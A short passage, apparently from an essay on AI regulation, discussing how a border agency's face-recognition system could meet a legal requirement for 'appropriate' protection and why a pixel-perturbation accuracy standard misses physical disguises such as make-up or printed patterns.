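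But the article requires only an "appropriate" level of protection, and it accepts detection and response as well as prevention. A border agency could meet it with a moderately robust model, a limit on repeated attempts and an officer who checks doubtful matches. Deciding how much protection is appropriate is harder. Regulators could require a minimum accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255, which is easy to measure, but someone trying to fool a border camera could use make-up, glasses or a printed pattern of any size, none of which has to stay within that limit.
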